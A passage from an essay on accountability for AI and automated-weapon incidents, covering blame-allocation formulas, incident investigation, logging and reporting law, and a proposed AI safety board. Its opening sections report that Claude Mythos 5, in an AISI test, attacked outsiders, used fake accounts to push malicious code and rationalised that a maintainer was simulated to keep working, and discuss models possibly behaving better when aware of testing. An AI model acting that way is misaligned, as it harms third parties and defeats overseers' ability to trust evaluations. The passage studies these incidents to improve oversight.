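Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar pattern after the July test. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. One cited the date, 2026, as evidence of simulation, although the date was correct. All 15 favoured continuing the task. They called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish, but they had no access to the training records and described their evidence as indirect.

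Written reasoning is still valuable because it shows what the model wrote before each action, which can reveal a plan or contradict a later explanation. Investigators can also question a model in ways they could not question the crew of the Vincennes. They can stop the record at any moment, put the same question to hundreds of copies, and vary the wording to see whether the answer changes.

### Interpretability as evidence

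Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the numbers inside it while it runs, instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic used two such tools. One translates activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. The other, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

Anthropic reported only that the results "weakly" suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than the model had internally. The translating tool can produce made-up details, and the template lens scores a single word without showing how the model used the idea. Anthropic gave more weight to cases where both tools pointed to the same concept. It trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

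These tools can currently suggest where to look and support a finding that rests on other evidence, but they are too weak to establish what a model "knew". A board or a court would want to know their error rates before relying on them for that. Engineers could estimate those rates by planting a fact or goal in a test model and asking analysts who haven't been told what it is to find it. They could also suppress the internal pattern that a tool has identified and replay the event. If the model's conduct changed, and suppressing unrelated patterns had no such effect, that would be evidence that the pattern helped cause the conduct.

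Another difficulty is that these methods require access to the model's internals, which its maker normally keeps private. AISI's inquiry relied on the model's actions, written reasoning and answers, so the interpretability evidence on Mythos 5 comes from the company that built it.

### Two inquiries with different interests

AISI and Anthropic both published their findings on the July test on 23 October 2026. AISI replayed the most serious run, while Anthropic examined that transcript in depth and reviewed the other eight. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's unsanctioned actions had affected real people and organisations, an admission that deserves weight because it reflects badly on the company's own product.

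Each organisation had a reason to emphasise the other's part in the incident. AISI had chosen the settings that made the incident possible, and its October report covers only the model's failures. But AISI had set out its own mistakes plainly in its August report. Anthropic had built the model, and in its first public statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it stressed the need to discuss "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". Anthropic was much more critical of Claude in its later assessments.

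The two groups discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is not fully independent. METR, an independent evaluator, is due to review the transcripts separately.

XenoSpectrum reports a disagreement over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude only that they can't tell which. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the training explanation, which would mean that its current products are safer. It also has some evidence for that explanation. In its September assessment, it found that extra alignment training, meant to make models act as intended, reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

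But that test did not measure attacks on outsiders, and AISI's doubt applies directly to the runs that did. For now, AISI's more cautious conclusion is better supported. If investigators can build replays that neither the old nor the new model can distinguish from real use, comparing the models only in those replays could reduce the uncertainty.

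## Dividing fault among several causes

Several things went wrong in AISI's July test, including open internet access, missing instructions and a model that kept attacking. Safety investigators usually list causes like these without stating how much each one contributed. Courts must often divide the fault, because they have to decide who pays. The jury in the Tesla case assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to the company. Computer scientists have proposed formulas that calculate such numbers from the structure of an accident, but the formulas leave out most of what makes a party blameworthy.

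### When one change would have made no difference

Lawyers usually start with the "but for" test, under which a factor caused a death if the death would not have happened without it. Gascoigne (2024), in *Causation & the 'but for' test*, describes the test as a "strong but not rigid" guide.

The test fails when there are more causes than were needed to produce the outcome. The UK Supreme Court discussed this problem in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), a case about business insurance during the pandemic. According to the commentary *The law of causation*, one of the court's examples was two hunters who shoot a hiker at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Under the test, neither hunter caused his death, because he would have died even if that hunter had not fired. In another example, twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen would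 have been enough.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* replaces the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor in question. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's six votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. For the bus, seven people would have to step back before it mattered whether an eighth did, so each person's degree is 1/8.

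The twenty degrees add up to 2.5, so they are not shares. The Shapley value, which economists devised for dividing the gains from joint work, gives shares that always add up to the whole. To apply it to an accident, an investigator adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and notes which one brings about the accident. A factor's share is the fraction of orders in which it does so. By symmetry, each person pushing the bus gets 1/20.

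*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) argues for using the Shapley value to divide blame. A fair division should assign all the blame, treat interchangeable parties equally and never reduce a party's blame because it contributed more. Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions.

### Four necessary causes and no ranking

A simplified version of the Tornado shootdown has four factors: the computer's broad criteria, the missing IFF reply, the lack of a wider air picture and the crew's decision to fire. If removing any one of them would have saved the aircraft, k is 0 for each, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over the 24 orders in which the four can be added. The accident happens only when all four are present, so the last one added completes it. Each factor comes last in six orders, so its share is one quarter.

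So neither formula ranks the factors. The shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the events into factors, so they can change without any new evidence about the accident. If the investigator counts the three American factors as one, "the battery", the British transponder's share rises from a quarter to a half. If the investigator instead splits the decision to fire into three factors (the rules, the training and the crew's choice), the transponder's share falls to a sixth.

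The model is also stricter than the RAF board was. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the board was certain about only one of these four factors, finding that an encrypted IFF reply "would have prevented" the engagement. It thought that a crew with a wider picture would have been "more likely" to recognise the jet, and that the computer would "probably" have changed the jet's label if the crew had waited. It wrote that the unloaded Mode 1 codes "increased the probability" of the accident.

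An investigator could build this uncertainty into the model. If a wider picture had a 60% chance of saving the aircraft, its average degree of responsibility would be 0.6, compared with 1 for the missing reply. The resulting ranking would only show how sure the board was that each factor mattered. The transponder would come first, although the ground crew had tested it and the airmen had no warning that it had failed.

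### Two faults that were each enough

Suppose that a missile battery recognises a friendly reply only if the battery has the day's code and its clock is right. Headquarters sent it the wrong code and set its clock an hour slow. Either mistake alone would make the battery reject the reply, so neither passes the "but for" test. Correcting one would make the outcome depend on the other, so k is 1 and each mistake has a degree of responsibility of one half. Each also has a Shapley share of one half.

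This assumes that the battery checks the code and the clock together. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle, which breaks when Suzy's rock hits it first. Suzy's degree of responsibility is one half, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, while Billy's degree of responsibility is zero. In the same way, if the battery checks the code first and rejects the reply without checking the clock, the slow clock's degree of responsibility is zero. Investigators therefore need to know in detail how the machine works before they can use the formula.

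The result is stranger when an operator also has to approve the shot, because headquarters can then reduce its share of the fault by making a second mistake. If headquarters makes one mistake, it and the operator each get half. If it makes two, either of which would be enough with her approval, the approval completes the accident in four of the six possible orders, so her share rises to two-thirds and headquarters' share falls to one-third. An investigator can avoid this by counting parties instead of mistakes, but then headquarters gets half however many mistakes it makes.

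The Shapley value is more useful for machines whose contributions vary in size. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) uses it to rank the automated systems in a group by how much each contributed to breaking a safety limit. An engineer could use the ranking to decide which system to examine first, but it would not show whether anyone had built or used that system carelessly.

### Duty, foresight, control and cost

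Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken. The definitions account for knowledge through a separate "degree of blame". In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and kill him, but only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because each had a 1/10 chance of firing the fatal shot. Chockler and Halpern add that in law, what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know.

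English and Scottish courts treat causation and blameworthiness as separate matters. In the 1969 case *Baker v Willoughby*, in which a car hit a pedestrian, Lord Reid held that even if the driver and the pedestrian had contributed equally to the accident, there was no presumption that they were equally to blame.

Blame for an automated weapon's error depends mainly on who had a duty to prevent it, what they could foresee, how much control they had and how burdensome prevention would have been. These criteria distinguish the four Tornado factors that came out equal under the formulas.

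| Factor | Who controlled it | What they could foresee | What prevention would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad criteria | Those who set up the computer for Iraq | Tests had shown that the system mislabelled some objects | New settings, and some risk of missing an unfamiliar missile |
| No IFF reply | RAF engineers and the equipment's designers | Any transponder can fail, though this one had passed its test | A radio check after take-off |
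| No wider air picture | Officers who put the battery on duty before its equipment arrived | The crew would know little about nearby aircraft | Less protection for ground troops, or for the battery itself |
| Decision to fire | The crew | Little, because they had learned to trust the system | Waiting, and perhaps being killed |

The case against the crew is the weakest, because they had followed their rules and the precaution open to them could have killed them. The case against those who chose the criteria is stronger, because they had warnings and more time. The officers who deployed the battery are harder to judge, since their reasons are not public.

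Cost matters because nobody has a duty to take every possible precaution. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. If an IFF check costs $50 of flying time and removes a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a $20 million jet, the expected loss from skipping it is $200, so skipping it would be careless even without counting the crew's lives. In war the figures are usually much less certain, and a precaution that protects one group may endanger another.

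### How firm is a percentage?

Courts that have to divide fault by percentage can disagree widely about the same facts. In the Scottish case *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus and a car hit her. The driver was doing about 50 mph and had seen the bus, but had not considered that a child might step out. The trial judge put 90% of the responsibility on the girl, according to an online summary of the case. The appeal court reduced her share to 70%, and the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50%, by three votes to two (The National Archives).

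The majority gave weight to the danger of driving. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains that courts expect more care from drivers because a car can do much more damage than a pedestrian. By the same reasoning, anyone who deploys a missile battery beside an air route has a heavy duty of care towards the aircraft using it.

A small change in the victim's share of fault can also greatly change the damages. In some American states, a victim who is 50% at fault gets nothing, while one who is 49% at fault gets 51% of the damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust their findings to avoid such thresholds. Acting as mock jurors, 199 American participants divided the fault in two invented accidents involving AI. Some then learned of a rule with a threshold and divided the fault again, with a calculator showing who would pay what.

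Participants crossed the threshold in only 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had learned only of rules without a threshold. Those who crossed it did not mention the money. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be paid, and gave the same reasons as before. Real jurors deliberate together and hear evidence for days, so they may behave differently. Still, a jury's percentage is best read as a judgment about who ought to pay as well as a finding about what happened.

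### Why safety investigators assign no shares

Nancy Leveson, whose approach McCarthy applied to the Tornado, sets out an investigation method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). It treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators first identify the hazard and map everyone and everything meant to control it, from equipment and operators up to managers and regulators. For each, they ask what it was supposed to do, what it did, what information it had and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. They finish by recommending changes to the system, and don't assign percentages of fault.

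For the Tornado, such an investigator would ask who was supposed to notice during the flight that the transponder had failed. Nobody could have, since the cockpit gave no warning and no controller was required to check. An investigator can work out a remedy from that finding, but not from a one-quarter share of the fault.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns against "root cause seduction", the comforting belief that an accident has one underlying cause. Investigators who hold this belief tend to blame an operator's error or a broken part, fix that, and then see the same accident again. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* gives an example from Leveson's work. Over seven years in the late nineteenth century, coupling railway carriages by hand killed about 16,000 American workers and disabled 170,000. Managers blamed the workers' mistakes.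 The death rate fell after the government banned coupling by hand.

Many of those workers may have been careless, and a jury could have assigned them most of the fault each time without preventing the next death. The party most at fault is not always the one best able to prevent another death. Assigning shares of fault could also make witnesses less willing to talk to a safety board.

CAST can't replace a court, however. Identifying missing controls doesn't entitle a bereaved family to damages, and an investigator who only asks why each decision seemed reasonable may never say that one was unreasonable.

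### How people divide blame between humans and machines

Jurors, officials and the public have their own intuitions about blame in these cases. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about a theft from bank accounts and had them rate each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

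| Who did what | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A human told an AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| A human told an AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| An AI also set the goal for itself | 49 | 73 |
| An AI told a human to make money, and the human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the crime, but they blamed a human who chose it more than an AI that did (94 versus 74). Whether the AI had also set its own goal made almost no difference.

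The number of parties in the story also affected how people assigned blame. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI that chose to hack as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the human's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the human had done the same thing. Adding a negligent developer also lowered the human user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's. A defendant who describes its system as many interacting parts could therefore shift blame without changing any facts, much as an investigator can change a Shapley share by splitting a factor.

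Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no difference in how people blamed humans and machines. Participants put more blame on whichever party broke a norm, and the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. Older experiments also conflict. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. The scenario seems to matter a great deal, so none of these results gives a general rule for how much people will blame a machine.

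Military examples are closer to the cases in dispute. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's thought experiment about the bombing of surrendering soldiers on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Half the stories had a human pilot and half had an AI. Participants held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but they held the commander more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The average responsibility assigned to pilot and commander together did not differ significantly between the two versions. In three American survey experiments, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found that people blamed a drone's operator less for civilian deaths as the drone's autonomy increased.

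These experiments are some evidence against the fear that the public will always make the operator a moral crumple zone. But the participants read a short, undisputed account of who decided what, which the public rarely has soon after a real accident.

A machine can't pay damages or go to prison, so a court has to assign any blame for its actions to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues examined who receives that blame. Of the 190 participants in this part of the analysis, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one accident. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

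Three participants had begun with the same figures: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company that deployed the AI, 35% for its user and 15% for the AI itself. One moved the AI's 15 points to the company. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

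In 73% of the 97 cases where a participant had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. That figure is based on the assumption that all of it should have gone to the company, which is debatable. In 27% of cases, the victim or user received more blame than they would have if the AI's share had been divided among the other parties in proportion to the blame they already had. This second figure is safer, but some participants might have changed their numbers on a second attempt anyway, and the experiment had no comparison group to show how many.

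### Does shared blame leave no one accountable?

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, insists that responsibility must not be diluted or shifted away from the humans who decide how to use force. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how both can happen at once. A firm cites the complexity of its system, while a rule requiring a "human in the loop" leaves a nurse to take the blame for a medical chatbot's bad advice.

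Experimental evidence supports the worry. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, people who gave an order rated their own responsibility for the outcome at 81% if a human carried it out and 82% if a robot did. When they passed on someone else's order, they rated their responsibility at 56%.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI limited each person to six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and the last flight crashed whatever they did. People with one option felt less responsible than the others, which is reasonable, since they could only accept it or refuse to act. But they did not hold the developer, who had designed the restriction, any more responsible than the other groups did.

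According to the Australian Army Research Centre, some military ethicists fear that soldiers who can blame a tool will take less care to avoid mistakes, while others expect such tools to reduce civilian casualties.

The objection is strongest against formulas that divide a fixed amount of blame. With a hundred marksmen instead of ten, each one's blame would fall from 1/10 to 1/100, although each had done the same thing. Criminal courts don't divide blame this way. If two people plan a murder together, the judge doesn't halve their sentences, and a commander is no less negligent because a programmer was negligent too.

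In civil law, joint and several liability lets a victim collect all the damages from any one of the parties at fault. Suppose a victim is 1% at fault for a loss of $100,000, a company 1% and a user 98%. The victim can claim $99,000 from the company, which then has to try to recover most of it from the user. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this rule for those who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. The rule protects victims when blame shifts from the AI to a user who has no money, but not when blame shifts to the victims themselves. In 23 of the 97 cases, blame shifted to the victims and none shifted to the user.

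The rule also works only if a court can order at least one party with money to pay. When an armed force and its contractor are both immune, a victim may be unable to collect from either. An inquiry can still hold people to account by naming each decision that contributed, the office responsible for making it properly, and what that office knew. The published findings on the Tornado did not do this, and that omission, more than the number of causes, is why nobody was held to account for the two deaths.

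## Preparing for AI incidents: logging, reporting and investigation duties

Investigators can identify the decisions behind a death only if someone recorded them and the investigators have a right to see the record. As of December 2026, few laws guarantee either. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but the EU has postponed them, and they do not cover weapons.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

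Under Article 12 of the Act, makers must design high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their working life. The high-risk list includes software for law enforcement, hiring, credit checks and critical infrastructure. The maker and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the log must cover events that help people spot dangers and monitor the system, which leaves the maker a lot of choice. A log could probably meet that standard without recording what the operator's screen showed.

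These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a week earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the National Law Review reports. AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery has until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for the leasing industry. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the delay covers most of the duties on high-risk systems.

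Even after those dates, the Act will not cover most of the machines that kill people in disputed circumstances. It leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws and excludes any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever built it. If a police force later adopts the same software, the Act covers that use.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

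The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, still dates from 2023. The June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update by early September, but none had appeared publicly by early December.

The 2023 text comes close to a logging rule in a few places. Designers must use data sources that relevant personnel can audit to a degree that suits the possible consequences of failure. AI in weapons must also be "traceable", which means that staff understand how it works and can audit the methods, data and documents behind it. This would help an investigator learn how engineers built a weapon, but not what it did at a given moment. Once a weapon is in service, the Pentagon's testing office can order staff to collect data from it, mainly to check that later changes have not weakened its safety features.

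The directive does not require a weapon to keep an event log, a crew to report a mistaken engagement, or anyone to investigate one. Other Pentagon rules fill part of the gap. Directive 2311.01, for example, requires personnel to report possible violations of the law of war, but an honest mistake may not be a violation.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. In the second review, the officials check that someone is monitoring for changes in data or surroundings that could cause a failure. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack are exempt from this review, although they still need testing and monitoring. The exemption covers weapons like Patriot and Aegis, the type involved in several of the best-documented mistakes.

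The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably does not cover Maven, the targeting software in use when the Minab school was hit. The CSIS proposal to treat some targeting software as an autonomous weapon might not change this, because it covers programs that can attack without further human intervention, but people approve Maven's targets.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says the operator and the chain of command are responsible, not the software. If that is the Pentagon's position, operators have the most to gain from a log of what the software displayed.

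### The UN talks

No treaty fills the gap. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Another United Nations transcript shows that Turkey joined the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

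Logging was a minor subject in these talks. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a working draft, prohibited using autonomous weapons against civilians, which the law of war already forbids, and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported early in 2026 that some participants wanted the draft to restore previously agreed wording on traceability. Even if restored, that wording would not yet bind anyone.

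The convention's review conference in November could have opened negotiations on a treaty. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules. But the conference works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Negotiators announced a compromise on 21 November. Countries will "elaborate" an instrument, which may or may not be binding, and the experts will report back in 2028.

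### Who must report, and how fast

Reporting laws for civilian AI are more developed. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both focus on developers of the most powerful models, which they identify by the number of calculations used in training.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
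| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The maker; an organisation using the system must alert the maker and the authorities immediately | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers, normally of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Serious incidents of the same kinds | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
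| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with thresholds close to California's, including annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

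The EU's duty to report incidents with high-risk systems is in a different chapter from the postponed logging rules. But the duty depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply. The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

In California, developers below the $500 million revenue threshold must still report incidents, but only those above it can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

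These definitions would have missed some of the most instructive recent incidents. California's SB 53 probably did not require a report of the UK AI Security Institute's July test, because nobody was hurt and Claude Mythos 5 deceived an outsider rather than its developer. The Minab strike is harder to classify. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but it exempts the federal government's lawful activity, and an inquiry would have to decide whether the strike was lawful.

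With a long reporting deadline, evidence can also be deleted before the report is due. Suppose an agent causes a death on day 0 and its developer deletes ordinary logs after 30 days, which was Anthropic's default in 2025. If the developer discovers the incident on day 20, California's 15-day limit lets it report on day 35, five days after the logs are deleted. A 72-hour limit would require a report by day 23. A duty to stop all deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident would work better than either limit, because it would not depend on how quickly officials act on a report.

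The EU Act contains a useful rule of this kind. After a serious incident, the maker must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Once it has informed them, the maker may make such changes, so the rule is weaker than a freeze.

### Who may enter, demand data and publish

European market surveillance authorities have the legal power to inspect premises without warning and to demand documents, training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But these bodies enforce rules on products, and the Act does not oblige them to publish an account of why someone died.

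California's emergency office mostly receives reports. From 2027 it must publish an anonymised yearly summary, which will show how many incidents companies reported but little about any one of them.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the outlet Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals in the US Congress that would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

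Two companies have voluntarily given outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, an independent evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI gave access to METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets them publish independently but allows the company to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

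METR's first report from inside Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the best evidence of how such access works. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which an evaluator controlled by its host would probably not have published. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason may be sound, but readers can't check the redacted evidence and have to rely on METR's judgment.

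The SAFE AI draft would give government evaluators a legal right to this kind of access. A company can let a private agreement lapse or leave an awkward subject out of its scope, but it could not limit a government evaluator in these ways. METR has one advantage over a government evaluator because no minister or agency head can order it to wait until after an election.

For an investigation, the most important term is who decides what to redact. Anthropic and OpenAI decide this for their own secrets. In an aviation case, a manufacturer can object that a document contains trade secrets, but US law lets the NTSB publish it after hearing the objection if public safety requires it.

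### A safety board for AI

In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, partly modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The case for such a board is stronger now because machines act on their own more often and their makers hold nearly all the evidence. Its value would depend on its legal design, as two less successful American boards show.

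The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, under an executive order, to study major hacks. The board could not subpoena anyone, but with Microsoft's cooperation it produced a harsh report on the company's security in 2024. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. An AI board would need a statute and members whom officials could not remove without cause.

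The board would also need money that the people it investigates do not control. Congress gives the NTSB about $140 million a year for a staff of roughly 400. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, gets about a tenth as much money, and the White House proposed closing it in 2025. A levy on large AI developers would be harder to cut in a single budget if the law fixed the rate. The companies would also need to have no say in how the board spent the money.

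Subpoena power matters most when a company does not volunteer its records. Microsoft's cooperation shows that a board can sometimes investigate without subpoenas, but Tesla and Cruise both failed to give officials the whole record. The power would also have to cover cloud providers and contractors, since a developer's logs may be stored on someone else's servers.

US military safety investigators promise some witnesses confidentiality, and in 1984 the Supreme Court let the Air Force refuse a public records request for such statements. An AI board could make the same promise, but the promise should not cover lies to the board or a witness's emails and code, which existed before the interview.

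If the law kept both a board's findings and the underlying evidence out of court, a company could protect itself by handing everything to the board, and families like Naibel Benavides Leon's would have no evidence to sue with. The same distinction between evidence and findings answers this worry. American aviation law bars the use of the NTSB's report in damages suits but generally allows the investigators' factual reports. An AI board could follow that pattern by publishing the logs and timeline separately from its conclusions.

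Opponents raise three practical difficulties, and secrecy is the hardest to overcome. A board that left out purely military accidents, as the NTSB does, could not investigate a case like Minab. Congress could give some board members security clearances and the right to send a classified report to its committees on the day the Pentagon receives it. The public would still see only part of the report, but the Pentagon could no longer withhold all of it, because people outside the department would already know its contents.

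METR is on both companies' lists of evaluators, which suggests that expertise is scarce. An AI board could make developers formal parties to an inquiry, as the NTSB did with Uber and Volvo, and hire evaluators as consultants. It would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, because an evaluator who had approved a model's safety tests should not judge why those tests missed something. Government specialists can have conflicts too. The AI Security Institute, for example, had set up the July test that went wrong.

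The remaining difficulty is deciding which incidents an investigating body should cover. A plane crash is easy to recognise, but almost any harm may soon involve AI. Disputes over jurisdiction can take years to resolve. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its owner, Transocean, resisted the Chemical Safety Board's subpoenas, arguing that the board had no authority over the accident. An appeals court ruled for the board more than four years after the explosion.

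A statute could reduce this risk by requiring an inquiry into any death where an AI system chose, ranked or carried out the fatal action, and by allowing the AI board to investigate near misses at its discretion. The NTSB would continue to investigate car and aircraft accidents, borrowing staff from the AI board. Near misses should be included because evidence of a fault can emerge before anyone dies. The Army received Israeli data on the Patriot's clock two weeks before the deaths at Dhahran.

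No country has tested a board of this kind on a learned model, so the argument for it rests on analogy. The analogy is good for civilian systems, where investigators can usually secure the machine and question its maker, but much weaker for battlefield weapons, because the enemy may hold the wreckage and the government may have reason to hide its own mistake.

### Model clauses

Buyers can put many of these duties into contracts without waiting for a board, including contracts for military systems that the AI Act excludes. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the June 2026 memorandum already deals with terms on disabling, degrading or materially modifying AI systems. A freeze after a death would fit with those terms. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and an armed force can choose not to enforce its own contracts. The duties on commanders and the last clause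 in the table therefore need a statute.

| Clause | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| The operator shall keep an event recorder running whenever the system can fire or act. The supplier shall prove by testing that the recorder cannot interrupt the system. | Dhahran: commanders left the recorders off |
| The log shall include what each operator's screen showed and what the crew said on internal voice circuits. | USS Vincennes: neither record was complete |
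| After a death, nobody shall update, retrain or erase any part of the system, including model weights and prompts, until the investigator has a copy. | *Benavides v. Tesla*: the car deleted its own copy of the data |
| Within 24 hours, whoever holds the log shall give the investigator all of it, with a hash and the start and end times. | Cruise: regulators said they saw only part of the video |
| Anyone who learns of a dangerous defect shall warn every user within 72 hours, giving the safe limit as a number and any temporary remedy. | Dhahran: the warning said only "very long run times" |
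| After a repair, a second person shall check the clamps and safety stops before anyone fires. | Lohatlha: the gun swung just after a repair |
| The crew going off duty shall give the next crew a written list of faults. | USS Gettysburg: the new team did not know about the IFF fault |
| A named officer shall sign for each change of settings and each decision to operate without required equipment. | Tornado ZG710: the battery lacked its communications equipment |
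| Targeting software shall show when a person last confirmed each label, and shall not rank a target whose label is older than a set limit. | Minab: the school was still listed as part of a naval base |
| Whoever tests an AI agent shall state the limits of the test, repeat them during long tasks and monitor the agent live. | The AI Security Institute's July test: the agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone |
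| The investigator shall publish a report, or an interim statement, within 12 months and give a reason for each redaction. The party under investigation shall have no power to delay it. | Minab: the Pentagon has held back the report |
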